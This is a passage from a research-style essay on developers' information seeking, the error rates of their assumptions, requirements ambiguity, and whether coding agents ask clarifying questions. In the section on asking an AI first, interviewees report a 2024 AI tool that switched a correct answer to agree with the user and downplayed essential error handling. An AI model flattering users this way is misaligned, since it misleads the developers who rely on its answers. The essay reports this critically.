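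A team often has to track down the same answer more than once. Microsoft developers rarely wrote down what a colleague had told them, even though they had gone to some trouble to get it. One reason was the effort of submitting a change just to add a comment. Some also felt that second-hand knowledge wasn't authoritative enough to put in the code. Others worried that a comment under their own name would make them look like the expert, which would presumably lead colleagues to ask them more questions.

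### Waiting and distance

In the bug story, the third developer was at lunch when the other two arrived. The first developer couldn't continue, so he switched to another task until they could all talk. He lost little time because the colleague was back the same day. In the first Microsoft survey, half of the developers said it was a serious problem to have to switch tasks because their current one was blocked, though a missing colleague is only one possible cause.

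Microsoft developers told LaToza and colleagues that emailed questions often took hours or days to get a reply and were frequently misunderstood. The writer of an email has to guess how much detail the reader needs, while someone explaining face to face can see at once whether the listener is lost or already knows this part.

Developers averaged 8.4 unplanned face-to-face meetings a week with teammates and 2.6 with people outside their team, although the numbers varied widely from person to person. LaToza and colleagues take this as a sign that the team boundaries were mostly in the right places. That is plausible for questions about code, because the team that owns a piece of code has most of the knowledge about it. But the figures would look the same if developers had needed people outside the team and hadn't known whom to ask. This is a concern for requirements, because the people who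 know the rules often work in finance, law or sales.

At the Brazilian organisation, the developers worked in Belém, but the customers were in Brasília, the database maintenance team in Curitiba and the database administrator in Rio de Janeiro. The developers could ask someone at the next desk about code, but they arranged a conference call with the customer when they needed a project's scope redefined. The cities share a time zone, so the team avoided the overnight wait for an answer from overseas.

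### Why people hold back

Hertzum notes that asking for help also has psychological downsides for the asker, such as expecting to look less competent, and that research on teamwork has mostly ignored them. Researchers typically describe a junior engineer getting a quick, useful opinion from the expert at the next desk, but they seldom ask whether the junior engineer hesitated first.

Several developers whom Starr and Storey interviewed preferred to try everything they could think of before asking anyone. Two strongly preferred to ask only when they felt "really truly stuck". One thought he should contact another group but decided against it because he still had ideas to test. Two others wanted to understand the problem better before asking. Pride may be part of the reason, but so is consideration for colleagues, since a vague question takes more of their time.

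Holding back from asking for help also has drawbacks. Developers described growing so tired and frustrated as a problem dragged on that they misread code. One had worked on a problem all week and had no patience left by Thursday afternoon. The developer said it was really helpful to have a coworker come in who was calm and not yet sick of the problem.

The interviews are about bugs, where the developer can see from a failure that something is wrong. An unclear ticket gives no such signal. A developer who reads "inactive" as "no login" can write the query, the tests and the warning email without ever feeling stuck. If developers treat tickets the way these interviewees treat bugs, they will ask only about the gaps that stop their work. That is an inference from a different kind of problem, and the 27 interviewees, whom Starr and Storey recruited partly through social media, are not a representative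 sample.

Newcomers have the most questions and arguably the most to lose by asking them. A mentor makes asking easier, because answering questions is then part of someone's job. Even so, 34% of the Microsoft developers said getting enough time with more knowledgeable senior colleagues was a serious problem. But in the open-plan office in Belém, newcomers were among those who spent the most time with colleagues, so reluctance doesn't stop every newcomer from talking to colleagues.

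### Asking an AI first

An AI assistant avoids several of these drawbacks. It is available at any hour, and a developer can ask it a basic question without a colleague finding out. *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (Al Haque, LaToza and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of people who had this option. It surveyed 128 people who work with software, about half of them developers, and interviewed 17. Of the 128, 89 had no more than about five years of professional experience, and nearly all of them used ChatGPT.

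Most respondents said they used AI tools for at least half of their information seeking. One interviewee said he tried the AI tool first and went to colleagues or mentors if he was still stuck. Another, a research engineer who worked with a renowned scientist, was still more likely to ask an AI about that scientist's field.

The research engineer also gave the clearest account of colleagues talking less. The company's chat channels for help with Python, Excel and web development had "mainly gone silent except for sharing bad AI answers". People preferred asking an AI to "outing themselves" for not knowing a convention or for making a silly mistake. Al Haque and colleagues report less face-to-face contact and less casual sharing of knowledge as a wider theme, but both accounts they quote for it come from this engineer, and nobody counted conversations before and after the tools arrived.

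Those channels covered public knowledge, such as how to write something in Python or Excel, and colleagues were only a convenient source of it. Interviewees still went to other developers, or to contracted support teams, when they needed specific knowledge or context, worked with specialised libraries, or wanted to know the coding patterns of a large code base. So the questions that moved to AI first were mostly not the ones whose answers fill gaps in a specification.

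A team could lose useful information when its developers ask an AI instead of a colleague. A developer who asks a colleague for help with a date function may mention that she is deleting old accounts, and the colleague may say that finance won't like that. An AI can't pass on a rule that nobody has written down, and a question only about dates wouldn't prompt it to mention finance. One interviewee complained that AI "only covers the range of questions I have in my mind".

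Developers can work around part of this by asking more widely. One interviewee had assumed that requests from customers' phones would stay below a certain limit, but they suddenly surged past it. He found a quick fix with an AI tool that day, and has since regularly asked it which unusual cases he might have missed. A model trained on text about many systems can identify risks such as traffic surges, which are common, but is much less likely to identify a rule that exists in only one shop.

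Trust was also a problem. One interviewee no longer knew when to believe an AI tool, because it had changed a correct answer to agree with what they were saying. Another said that in code reviews the tool presented essential error handling as a possible improvement. A good colleague might have stood by the correct answer and said that the error handling was required.

These accounts describe 2024 tools, which often had no access to the project. Current coding agents can search the whole code base and its recent history, so they can answer some of the questions that interviewees still took to colleagues, especially about coding patterns. The questions left for people will increasingly be about intentions, permissions and unwritten rules. Developers who have fallen out of the habit of talking to colleagues may find it harder to know whom to ask about those.

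## How often developers' assumptions turn out to be wrong

A developer who doesn't ask anyone works from an assumption. The risk depends on the overturn rate, the share of checked assumptions that turn out wrong. Suppose the developer makes ten assumptions about the deletion ticket. The manager's answers and the tests settle six of them, and two of those six turn out wrong. The overturn rate is then two in six, because the four unchecked assumptions don't count.

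To measure directly how often developers' assumptions are wrong, a researcher would have to record each assumption before the developer learns the right answer, because someone who has just heard it may believe she had thought so all along. For example, the developer might write down that "inactive" in a ticket means no login for a year. The researcher would then ask the manager what "inactive" means, without mentioning the developer's guess, and compare the two answers. The researcher would also have to cover every gap in the ticket, including those the developer would never have asked about.

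Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often developers' assumptions about unclear requirements turn out to be wrong. Ko and colleagues found that developers at Microsoft learned only in hindsight whether a theory about a bug was right, and that few considered more than one theory at a time, but they didn't check the answers the developers got. The other evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns how code behaves, not what a client wants.

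### Predictions and assumptions written down in advance

*Impact of Experience on Maintenance Skills* (Jørgensen and Sjøberg, 2002) comes closest to measuring directly how often developers' assumptions turn out to be wrong. The study followed 54 randomly selected maintainers, who correct and extend existing software, through one task each in the maintenance department of a large Norwegian company. Once a maintainer understood the task, but before any design or programming, an interviewer asked, "Do you think you know how to solve the task?" Maintainers were to say yes only if they saw a very low risk of major unexpected problems. As soon as they finished the task, they told the interviewer whether they had run into any.

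In Jørgensen and Sjøberg's published task-by-task data, 10 of the 33 maintainers who said "yes" (30%) hit a major unexpected problem, compared with 8 of the 21 who said "maybe" or "no" (38%).

A confident yes covers many assumptions, and one wrong assumption is enough to cause trouble. The failure rate per assumption could therefore be much lower than 30%. If every task rested on five independent assumptions, for example, each would need to fail only about 7% of the time to cause trouble in 30% of tasks. Most of the problems were of three kinds: tasks that proved more complicated than expected, side effects elsewhere in the program, and changed or incomplete requirements and trouble communicating with the customer. Only the last kind involves a specification gap, and Jørgensen and Sjøberg don't say how many problems belonged to it.

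*Managing assumptions during agile development* (Ostacchini and Wermelinger, 2009) describes a log of individual assumptions that Ostacchini kept for three months in 2008. He was managing a small British team that wrote software for a large engineering consultancy. Of the 50 assumptions in the final log, 33 had failed, which looks like an overturn rate of 66%.

But 66% is far too high as an estimate for all the team's assumptions, because the log left out most of the ones that caused no trouble. Of the 33 failures, 31 were logged only because they had failed. Ostacchini found 17 of these by going back over the previous three months, and the other 14 came to light when they went wrong. He recorded just 19 assumptions while they still held, and two of those (11%) had failed by the end. That rate may well be too low, since he watched those assumptions for three months at most. None of the 11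 assumptions that the team newly made while he was watching failed, but with so few cases, the true rate could still be up to about 24%.

An assumption in this log could fail without anyone having misread a requirement. For example, the team assumed that emailed zip files were a suitable way to deliver pictures from an image library, and they were until a Microsoft Office update stopped staff from opening them. Still, 20 of the 33 failed assumptions came from specifications, and about 14 of those failed through a change request. Some of the 14 were probably misunderstandings that a client corrected, but in others the client may have wanted something new.

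Ostacchini found it hard to think about assumptions while doing his ordinary work. He couldn't spot unstated ones during a requirements meeting, so he searched for them once a week, which at first took more than three hours. The team stopped keeping the log after the trial. That may be one reason direct measurements are so scarce.

An easier way is to collect assumptions that developers have already written down. *Automatic Identification and Extraction of Assumptions on GitHub* (2023) searched code changes and tickets for sentences containing words such as "assume" or "assumption". Someone could then check whether each assumption held. But the paper left implicit assumptions for later work, and a developer who reads "inactive" as "no login" without considering other meanings won't write "assuming" anywhere.

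### False assumptions about what code does

In *Developers Ask Reachability Questions*, LaToza and Myers (2010) studied what caused bugs that developers had just introduced into a program. Thirteen developers each had an hour and a half for each of two tasks in jEdit, a 54,720-line text editor that they had never worked on. Both tasks involved code that controls when the editor updates something. To find tasks that required understanding the design, LaToza and Myers had searched the program's comments for the word "HACK", which its programmers use to mark a clumsy solution.

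The developers spent 68% of their time investigating the code, yet half of the changes they implemented contained a bug. At an average of 1.2 implemented changes per task, that is about 16 of 31 changes. For each faulty change, LaToza and Myers checked whether the developer had asked a question or made an assumption about the point that went wrong. They could connect eight of the bugs to a *reachability question*, a question about what code can run before or after a given point in the program. They attributed 75% of the eight (six bugs) to a false assumption and 25% (two bugs) to a question that the developer had asked but failed to answer correctly. However, their own list of the bugs has five and three, which would lower the 75% to 63%.

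One developer assumed that a piece of code was fast enough to run more often, but it triggered a hidden call to an extremely slow library function. Two bugs came from assuming that one piece of code ran only after another had, when in several situations it ran without the other having run first.

The 75% is the proportion of eight bugs that began with a false assumption, not the proportion of assumptions that were false. Nobody counted the correct assumptions. Dividing by the number of changes is more informative. Five or six bugs in about 31 changes means that 16% to 19% of changes contained a bug due to a false assumption about what runs when. The other eight or so bugs may have come from false assumptions about other matters, so the share of changes with a bug due to any false assumption about the code could be as high as half.

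Some false assumptions never reached a finished change. One developer wanted to know every event that could trigger a certain update, found no practical way to get the answer, and hoped that his guess would work. He wrote the change, tested it, and learned that it could never have worked. Testing exposed his false assumption with little effort, but it could not have exposed a misread requirement. Developers abandoned about eight changes, and two thirds of those contained bugs.

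These rates probably overstate what happens on an ordinary day. The code was unfamiliar and badly designed in the places that mattered, time was short, and several of the developers had little experience with large programs. One participant called the tasks typical of a "bad day". But experience didn't remove the problem, since the three most experienced developers introduced three of the eight bugs.

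*How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change* (1998), a long industrial study, found similar errors in familiar code. As a normal part of planning two releases, developers on one project predicted which classes a requested change would affect. The classes they named were mostly correct, but many more classes changed than they had predicted, and they were unaware of how accurate their predictions were. Their accuracy therefore looks poor if one also counts their unstated belief that nothing else would need to change.

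### Guesses about the cause of a bug

A debugging hypothesis is a guess about why a program misbehaves. Unlike an assumption, it is a guess the developer means to test, but researchers can record it before it is tested. Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) did this in *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* with 20 participants from a graduate software engineering course, who had from zero to 20 years of industry experience, with a median of two.

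Each participant worked on three web programs of 36 to 45 lines, taken from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. For the first seven minutes they had the bug report and could run the program but not see its code. They then had ten minutes with the code and its documentation, and finally 20 minutes in which they could edit and run everything. At each stage they wrote down their hypotheses, so they couldn't quietly drop the bad ones. In some sessions they also received hints. The 20 sessions without hints produced these results:

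| Stage | Hypotheses so far | Correct | Not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running program only | 27 | 3 | 89% |
| Code and documentation added | 35 | 9 | 74% |
| Free to edit and run the code | 38 | 15 | 61% |

The totals carry over from one stage to the next, and participants could revise what they had written earlier. By the end, three in five hypotheses were still not correct. This is partly because Alaboudi and LaToza encouraged participants to list as many hypotheses as they could, while each program had a single defect. If only one hypothesis per session can be right, at least 18 of the 38 (47%) had to be wrong. The scoring was also strict, so a hypothesis that blamed "a third party library" in general counted as incorrect even if the fault lay in how the program used the library.

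The results look much better when counted by person. In 15 of the 20 sessions, the participant had a correct hypothesis by the last stage, so only 25% ended without one. That figure is more relevant to how often a developer stays on the wrong track, while the 89% and 74%, which come from the same sessions, are more relevant to whether to rely on a colleague's first guess.

The programs were tiny, and the participants had no internet access and no colleague to ask. In a larger program, developers have more places to look and more ways to be wrong, but a developer who has worked on it for years will recognise some of its bugs at once.

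### Actions that developers took back

In *A Tale from the Trenches*, Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2020) used an even smaller unit, the single action, such as reading a file, editing a line or running the program. They watched ten developers at an American software startup do routine work for up to an hour each and divided the work into 2,084 actions. They marked an action as reversed if the developer later had to undo, redo or discard it. They also marked actions that showed a *cognitive bias*, a systematic departure from sound reasoning, such as sticking to a first idea despite contrary evidence.

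| | Actions | Later reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a bias | 953 | 759 | 80% |
| Without a bias | 1,131 | 345 | 31% |
| All | 2,084 | 1,104 | 53% |

These developers reversed more than half of their actions. The most common bias was fixation, which includes holding on to an initial assumption too long. It accounted for 477 actions, and the developers reversed 428 of them.

These figures don't mean that 53% or 80% of assumptions are wrong, because one wrong assumption can lead to many reversed actions. One developer reversed 91 actions because he wrongly assumed that an error came from the way he had written a database-style query. He tried five versions of the query before he noticed that his programming environment had stopped working, and after a restart he had to try all five again. Many other reversed actions involved no assumption about the program. A developer who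 reads a file twice, for example, hasn't necessarily been wrong about anything.

The link between bias and reversal may also be weaker than it looks. The researchers used the whole record to decide which actions were biased, including what the developers said when things went wrong. Developers reversed all 76 of the actions that the researchers attributed to uncritical trust in a tool or similar source, and all 62 that relied on a default. These 100% reversal rates suggest that a reversal sometimes led the researchers to notice the bias.

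The abstract of a later version, *Cognitive Biases in Software Development*, gives about 70% as the share of observed actions that involved a bias, but the body of the article gives 46%. The 70% is the share of *reversed* actions that involved a bias.

Observing a developer for an hour also can't show whether the client wanted the result. Even if the developer never reversed an action, the client may have rejected the resulting feature the following month.

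### Why answers to questions overstate the error rate

Developers ask mainly about things they already doubt, so counting how often the answers differ from what they expected would probably overstate how often their assumptions are wrong. The count would leave out the assumptions they feel sure of, which ought to be right more often.

Suppose a developer makes 100 assumptions in a month. She has doubts about 20 and asks, and 8 of the 20 turn out wrong. She takes the other 80 for granted, and 8 of those are wrong too. The error rate is 40% for the assumptions she asked about, but 16% for all her assumptions. In general, if she asks about a share *d* of her assumptions, the overall rate is *d* × (error rate when in doubt) + (1 − *d*) × (error rate when sure). Someone who studies only her questions can measure the first error rate but not the second.

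The size of the distortion depends on how reliably developers doubt the assumptions that are wrong. The Norwegian maintainers seem to have been rather poor at this. Those who had doubts ran into major problems in 38% of tasks, compared with 33% for all maintainers, and with only 54 tasks a gap that small could easily be chance. If only the maintainers with doubts had asked for help, 10 of the 18 tasks that went wrong would have gone ahead without it.

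Jørgensen and Sjøberg also treated each maintainer's answer as a forecast, with yes meaning that no major problem would occur. The forecasts were wrong for 23 of the 54 tasks. A rule that predicted trouble for any change of 75 lines or more was wrong for 19, although it used the final size of the change, which the maintainers didn't have when they made their forecasts. Predicting "no major problem" every time would have been wrong for only 18. More experienced maintainers didn't forecast any better, even though those who had worked longer on the same application ran into fewer problems.

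In an experiment reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged whether statements written by a language model correctly described what must be true after a piece of code has run. They were much better at recognising correct statements than at catching incorrect ones, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those who caught an incorrect statement took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. The experiment didn't test programmers' own assumptions, but a developer who reads a ticket quickly and finds it plausible is in much the same position.

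Developers may also hide doubt to look competent. In early results from follow-up studies, Jørgensen and Sjøberg found that other software professionals judged confident forecasters more knowledgeable than hesitant ones, even when the hesitant forecasts were clearly more accurate.

If the assumptions developers doubt enough to ask about are wrong more often than the rest, an error rate based on answered questions will overstate the rate for all assumptions, but nobody knows by how much.

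### The ranges that can be defended

It makes no sense to average these rates, because each has a different denominator.

| Study | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Jørgensen and Sjøberg | 30% had a major unexpected problem | 33 tasks that a maintainer felt sure of |
| Ostacchini and Wermelinger | 66% failed | 50 logged assumptions, most of the failures logged afterwards |
| Ostacchini and Wermelinger | 11% failed within three months | 19 assumptions logged while they still held |
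| LaToza and Myers | 75% began with a false assumption (63% by their own list) | 8 bugs about what code can run when |
| Alaboudi and LaToza | 61% were not correct | 38 guesses about the cause of a bug |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 53% had to be undone, redone or discarded | 2,084 small actions |

The 75%, 61% and 53% figures can't be averaged to show that developers are wrong most of the time. The first excludes every change that worked, the second comes from people who were asked for several guesses about a single cause, and the third can count one mistake 91 times. For the same reasons, the average would be an unreliable basis for forecasting what coding agents will get wrong.

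In difficult, unfamiliar code, somewhere between 16% and 50% of changes contained a bug caused by a false assumption about how existing code behaves. The range is probably lower for familiar code, but nobody has measured it in the same way. The evidence doesn't show what share of all such assumptions are wrong.

Most first guesses about the cause of an unfamiliar bug are wrong. In the lab, 61% to 89% were wrong, depending on how much the developer had seen. These figures come from developers who were asked to write down every guess they had.

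At one Norwegian company more than twenty years ago, about 30% of the 33 maintainers who believed they knew how to do a task were wrong. With so small a sample, the company's true rate could have been anywhere from about 17% to 47%, and rates elsewhere may differ.

There is no defensible range for how often developers' assumptions about what a client or manager wants turn out to be wrong. The closest evidence is Ostacchini's log, in which change requests overturned about 14 assumptions that came from specifications. Nobody knows how many other assumptions from the same specifications turned out to be right, so the error rate can't be calculated. If the developer reads "inactive" as "no login" and doesn't ask, she has no published figure for how likely she is to be wrong.

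## How much ambiguity gets past a human team

When a developer takes "inactive" to mean "no login" and believes that this is the only possible meaning, researchers call it *subconscious disambiguation*.

### Readings that nobody notices

Berry's *Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Documents* (2007) gives a harmless-looking example: "The spam filter only marks the e-mail it considers to be spam." Berry finds three reasonable readings, each requiring a different program.

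| What "only" limits | May the filter delete spam? | May it mark other email? |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter does to spam (it marks it, nothing more) | No | Yes |
| Which email the filter marks (spam, nothing else) | Yes | No |
| Both | No | No |

Suppose a programmer assumes the second reading and adds a step that deletes marked email after a month. If the client meant the first, a customer whose invoice was marked as spam will lose it. The programmer's own tests won't catch the mistake.

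Strictly, "only" belongs directly before the words it limits. Berry points out that most native English speakers put it before the main verb regardless of which words it limits, and that readers usually guess the intended meaning because the literal one makes little sense. Readers can't safely guess here because all three meanings make sense. The writer may be as unaware of the other readings as the programmer is.

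Other ambiguities aren't grammatical. *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001) repeats an example in which software must shut off a water tank's pumps if the level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". Because the level constantly varies, this could refer to its mean, median, root mean square (an average that gives high values more weight) or minimum over the four seconds. The software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing the alternatives. With large, rapid waves, the level keeps dipping below 100 metres, so the pumps keep running while the water is dangerously high. Engineers in many other branches would usually have read the requirement as referring to the root mean square.

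Readers can spot some ambiguities only if they know the subject or the rest of the document. One document that Kamsties studied had 54 of these and only four that came from the language itself.

Kamsties and colleagues also ran experiments with students at two German universities. Students who turned a requirements document into a more formal model noticed 9% of its ambiguities. Teams of three reviewers, spending a total of 4.5 hours with a special checklist, found 18%, or 25% if the checklist suited the type of software. But the students who built models interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly. Even if every ambiguity they noticed was among the other 28%, they misread about a fifth of the total without knowing it. This is the closest available figure to an overturn rate for readings of a requirement, though it comes from students.

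### What interviewers miss while they listen

In a conversation, a listener can ask about something unclear at once, but only if she notices it. Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues tested this in *Interview Review* with 42 students at one American and one Australian university. Half played customers and had a week to think of a mobile app they would like to commission for $30,000. The other half played analysts and interviewed them about it in slots of about half an hour.

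Afterwards, each analyst listened to a recording of the interview and noted which unclear points they had asked about at the time and which they noticed only on listening. A student who had played the customer in a different interview also reviewed the recording. Of all the ambiguities found, the analysts had raised 32% during the interview. The other 68% were found only on review: 26% by the analyst alone, 37% by the second listener alone, and 5% by both. With so little overlap, a third listener would probably have found more.

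Some of the 68% were missing information rather than words with two readings, because the students were told to stop the recording whenever they would have liked to ask about the purpose of something or wanted more detail. People who have to look for questions will also think of some that don't matter. Nobody built the apps, so the experiment can't show how many of the missed points would have led to the wrong software.

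Training may make a difference. At the American university, where the course had focused more on ambiguity, 35% of the points came up only in the interview, compared with 8% at the Australian one. The students also differed in other ways, such as their level of study and whether the exercise counted towards their marks.

### Do ambiguous documents ruin projects?

If people miss this much ambiguity, it ought to make projects fail, and many in the field believe it does. There was little evidence for this when de Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, examined a failed data-processing system. The project had taken more than 40,000 hours of work, about 21 person-years, against an estimate of 10,000 hours. It was cancelled in May 2009 after an independent team found over 100 blocking issues in acceptance tests. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous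 requirements had caused many of these issues.

De Bruijn and Dekkers took a sample of 102 of the 279 requirements, with each category represented, and tested it for ambiguity in three ways:

- Three professionals who didn't know the project wrote down how they understood each requirement, then compared notes. They disagreed on 66 of the 102.
- Two people, one of them a software engineer new to the project, went through the sample with a checklist of known types of ambiguity. They marked 82.
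- A program that analyses Dutch grammar found more than one possible sentence structure in 94 and failed to analyse seven. Only one requirement had a single structure.

The grammar program is a poor guide to misunderstandings because it counts structures that no human reader would consider. The three professionals' disagreement over about two thirds of the sample matters more.

The testers reported 256 issues, of which 109 were blocking or urgent and concerned the software itself. De Bruijn and Dekkers analysed 40 of these 109 to find out what had caused them. They chose 35 at random and the other five because ambiguity looked like a possible cause.

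| Cause | Issues |
|---|---|
| Incorrect implementation, acknowledged by the contractor | 27 |
| Missing requirement | 5 |
| Feature existed, but the testers didn't know about it | 3 |
| Nobody could reproduce the issue | 3 |
| Request for a new feature | 1 |
| Ambiguous requirement | 1 |

The one ambiguous requirement was that certain processing finish "within a reasonable time frame". An engineer spent about 550 hours making it faster, roughly 2% of the overrun, and it was still unclear what speed would be acceptable.

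Including the five suspicious issues should, if anything, have made ambiguity look more important than it was, but the definition of ambiguity had the opposite effect. De Bruijn and Dekkers blamed ambiguity only if the software satisfied one valid reading of a requirement and the testers rejected it because of another. If the contractor had admitted to misunderstanding a requirement, the issue could have been counted among the 27 incorrect implementations. They rechecked 13 of those and found no misreadings, but they did not recheck the other 14.

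*Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues, 2013) examined the same question in a successful project, which had 205 requirements and a team that tested the software continually. According to *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* (Ribeiro, 2016), three of the 100 defects sampled in that project came from ambiguous requirements, and all three were cheap to repair. The share in the failed project was almost the same, at 2.5%.

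### Ambiguities that whole teams missed

Ribeiro was not satisfied with these results, because a random sample can easily miss a rare ambiguity with serious consequences. She looked instead for *persistent ambiguity*, which survives repeated inspection because people don't know it exists. She expected to find it in sentences with a misplaced "only" or "also", an unclear "it" or "this", a plural that could mean each item or the whole group, a missing word, or an "if not" that could refer to several conditions.

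One company gave Ribeiro 277 pages of requirements, 12,054 in all, for three systems that it had built for its own use and was running successfully. She searched for words that often signal ambiguity and read each one in context. She dropped any ambiguity that the engineers had visibly discussed or that knowledge of the business would probably resolve, which left 18. Eleven involved words such as "this", six involved plurals, and one involved a misplaced modifier.

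These ambiguities were spread unevenly. The shortest document had 12 in 40 pages, while another had two in 112 pages. Ribeiro attributes this partly to differences in how the teams wrote.

She then asked the chief requirements engineer of each project about the ambiguities that seemed most likely to cause damage. The engineers had time for only four of the 18. They hadn't noticed any of the four before, and one of the sentences had five possible readings. Yet they said everyone on the team had understood each sentence the same way, and none of the four had caused harm.

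*The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications* (Ribeiro and Berry, 2020) concludes that a serious requirements process is enough to make everyone involved arrive at the same reading. Four cases are thin evidence for that. Even if half of all such ambiguities caused damage, a random sample of four would have about a 6% chance of including none that did, though Ribeiro had picked the ones that looked most dangerous. The evidence also relies on what three chief engineers remembered, since nobody separately asked the other team members how they had read the sentences. The company was unusually careful, too. It finished the requirements before beginning development and gave each project enough people and time.

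Still, the results are more credible because of who obtained them. Berry has spent years warning about ambiguity, helped write the paper by Philippo and colleagues, and supervised Ribeiro's thesis. Ribeiro set out to find expensive ambiguity that the earlier studies might have missed, and didn't find any.

### Harmless, or repaired in time?

One explanation is that most ambiguity is harmless, because people with similar knowledge settle on the same meaning. Berry offers the sentence "All persons have a unique national insurance number." Grammatically, everyone could share one number, but no programmer would build that. The other explanation is that ambiguity does mislead people, but conversation, review and testing correct the misunderstandings before they do damage. K C and colleagues give this second explanation for ordinary industrial projects, where they say ambiguity is rarely a problem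 because people talk it through.

Ribeiro's four cases seem to favour the first explanation, because the team hadn't noticed the ambiguities and so couldn't have discussed them. But she attributes the shared readings to the team's knowledge of how the business worked, and thinks they came about through constant discussion during the project. If she is right, discussion helped even though the team never talked about the ambiguous sentences themselves.

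The failed project gives stronger support to the second explanation. The three professionals had knowledge similar to the developers' but hadn't spoken to the customer. They came up with two readings for 41 requirements and three readings for another 25. If the customer had a single meaning in mind for each requirement, at least one person was wrong about each of the 41, and at least two were wrong about each of the 25. That makes at least 91 wrong readings out of 306, or 30%.

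A developer who misread requirements at that rate would have got about 83 of the 279 wrong. But if one issue in 40 is typical, ambiguity caused only about three of the 109 serious issues. Some of this difference could exist even if the developers resolved none of the ambiguity, because the customer might have accepted either reading in some cases, and testers would have rated other misreadings as minor or overlooked them. But unlike the three professionals, the developers knew from the start that the requirements were unclear, held workshops with the customer to clarify them, and worked out an elaborate design. At least some of this very likely helped them avoid misreadings.

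Each explanation is probably right about some ambiguities, but they make different predictions for a worker who doesn't talk to anyone. If ambiguity is harmless, he should do about as well as a team, as long as he knows the subject and the business as well as they do. If conversation repairs it, he will build the misreadings that a team would have corrected, and general knowledge won't help him where the answer depends on what this customer wants. The students' results suggest that he would get most ambiguities right and perhaps a fifth to a quarter wrong. The three professionals did at least as badly, although their 30% is a share of all requirements, not just the ambiguous ones.

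*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), a paper on code that language models generate from ambiguous requirements, observes that existing techniques for dealing with ambiguity rely on people who can clarify, negotiate and refine what they want. A coding agent with no one to ask has only the requirements document, without the workshops to clarify it. It may well assume correctly that people don't share national insurance numbers, but it is much less likely to guess what one customer considers a reasonable time.

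Better writing can only partly replace the conversation. De Bruijn and Dekkers rewrote five ambiguous requirements in about half a day, and reviewers then found a single reading for four of them. But nobody checked whether the new versions still expressed what the customer wanted. If the person rewriting a requirement misreads it, the clearer text will lead every later reader to the same mistake. Kamsties and colleagues describe the same danger when an engineer translates a document into a formal language.

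A document that looks clear might be riskier than an obviously poor one. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that developers ask questions about the poor one but have false confidence in the other. They didn't test this, but it fits the deletion ticket, which is short, grammatical and easy to misread.

### Missing requirements are a different problem

A missing requirement can be harder to notice than an ambiguous one because there is no wording to question. The deletion ticket, for example, omits the finance rule, so a careful reader could read every word and still not discover it.

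Missing requirements caused far more trouble than ambiguous ones in the failed project. At least 15 of the 40 issues concerned something that no requirement covered, while one came from ambiguity. Of those 15, five were issues that de Bruijn and Dekkers classified as missing requirements, and one was a request for a new feature. The other nine were among the 13 incorrect implementations they rechecked, and the contractor had accepted them as bugs because the testers' wishes seemed reasonable. Some of the 15 were comments on design choices that the contractor had been free to make, rather than failures to write down a real need.

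Issue reports from another company show a similar pattern. *Identifying relevant Factors of Requirements Quality* (2024), an industrial case study, sorts statements in the reports by the requirements flaw that led to the problem. Of 79 statements, 53 (67%) concerned missing requirements, 11 inconsistent ones and eight (10%) ambiguous ones. The missing requirements mostly led to bugs or missing features.

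The difference may be smaller than these counts suggest. A user who can't find a feature knows it is missing and can report it, but a misread requirement often looks like an ordinary bug, and whoever fixes it may never trace it to the wording. Still, 53 to eight is a large difference, and the failed project supports the same conclusion even though de Bruijn and Dekkers were looking for ambiguity.

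NaPiRE, an international series of practitioner surveys on requirements problems, also lists incomplete or hidden requirements separately from those that are too abstract and allow several interpretations (*Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, 2016). In a NaPiRE survey of agile projects, which deliver software in short cycles and rely heavily on conversation, respondents ranked poor communication, both within the team and with the customer, among their top problems (*Requirements Engineering Practice and Problems in Agile Projects*, 2017). This is a reason not to assume that conversation always makes up for what the document lacks. Both findings rest on respondents' opinions about which problems occur, not on counts of the failures those problems caused.

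A team can settle an ambiguous requirement by asking the person who wrote it, but a finance rule missing from the requirements will come up in a workshop only if the organisers think to invite someone from finance.

### How many wrong assumptions reach users

None of these studies measured the human escape rate, because none followed a team's wrong assumptions through to release. Philippo and colleagues counted three defects from ambiguity, but the original number of misreadings could have been 100 or only three. The 3% is a share of defects and shouldn't be used as an escape rate.

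The failed project allows a rough estimate for an earlier stage, acceptance testing. If the developers at first misread about 83 requirements, as the three professionals' results suggest, and about three of those misreadings caused serious issues in the acceptance tests, then about 4% reached that stage. With only 40 issues analysed, the true number could be as high as 14, or 17%. Both figures depend on the guess that the developers started out no better than the professionals. They also exclude minor issues, and they don't cover release because the project ended before anyone used the system.

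A misreading is most likely to escape when everybody shares it. If the developer, the reviewer and the tester all take "inactive" to mean "no login", the code passes every check they make, and only someone who understands the word differently can object. Many teams have no independent testers like those on the failed project, who had a fair chance of reading the original document differently because they worked directly from it and had little contact with the developers.

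In Ribeiro's projects, the reading that everyone shared was correct in all four cases, and the systems had been in use for a few years without any known damage from the wording. But a misunderstanding can also pass review and testing and do great harm, as it did when Atlassian deleted 883 sites. That is one case, and nobody has counted the misunderstandings that the company's checks caught.

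## Whether coding agents notice a gap and ask about it

Coding agents can ask questions through the question tool in Claude Code, the planning mode in Codex, and an interactive mode in Cursor, a competing product. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, the agent can send a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but it waits for a reply on consequential decisions. An agent that behaved like this could write the query for the deletion ticket but wait to run it until the manager had decided what "inactive" means. This is OpenAI's description of its own product, and it doesn't include figures on how often the model asks.

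All of these features depend on the agent noticing that there is something to ask about.

### Why guessing pays

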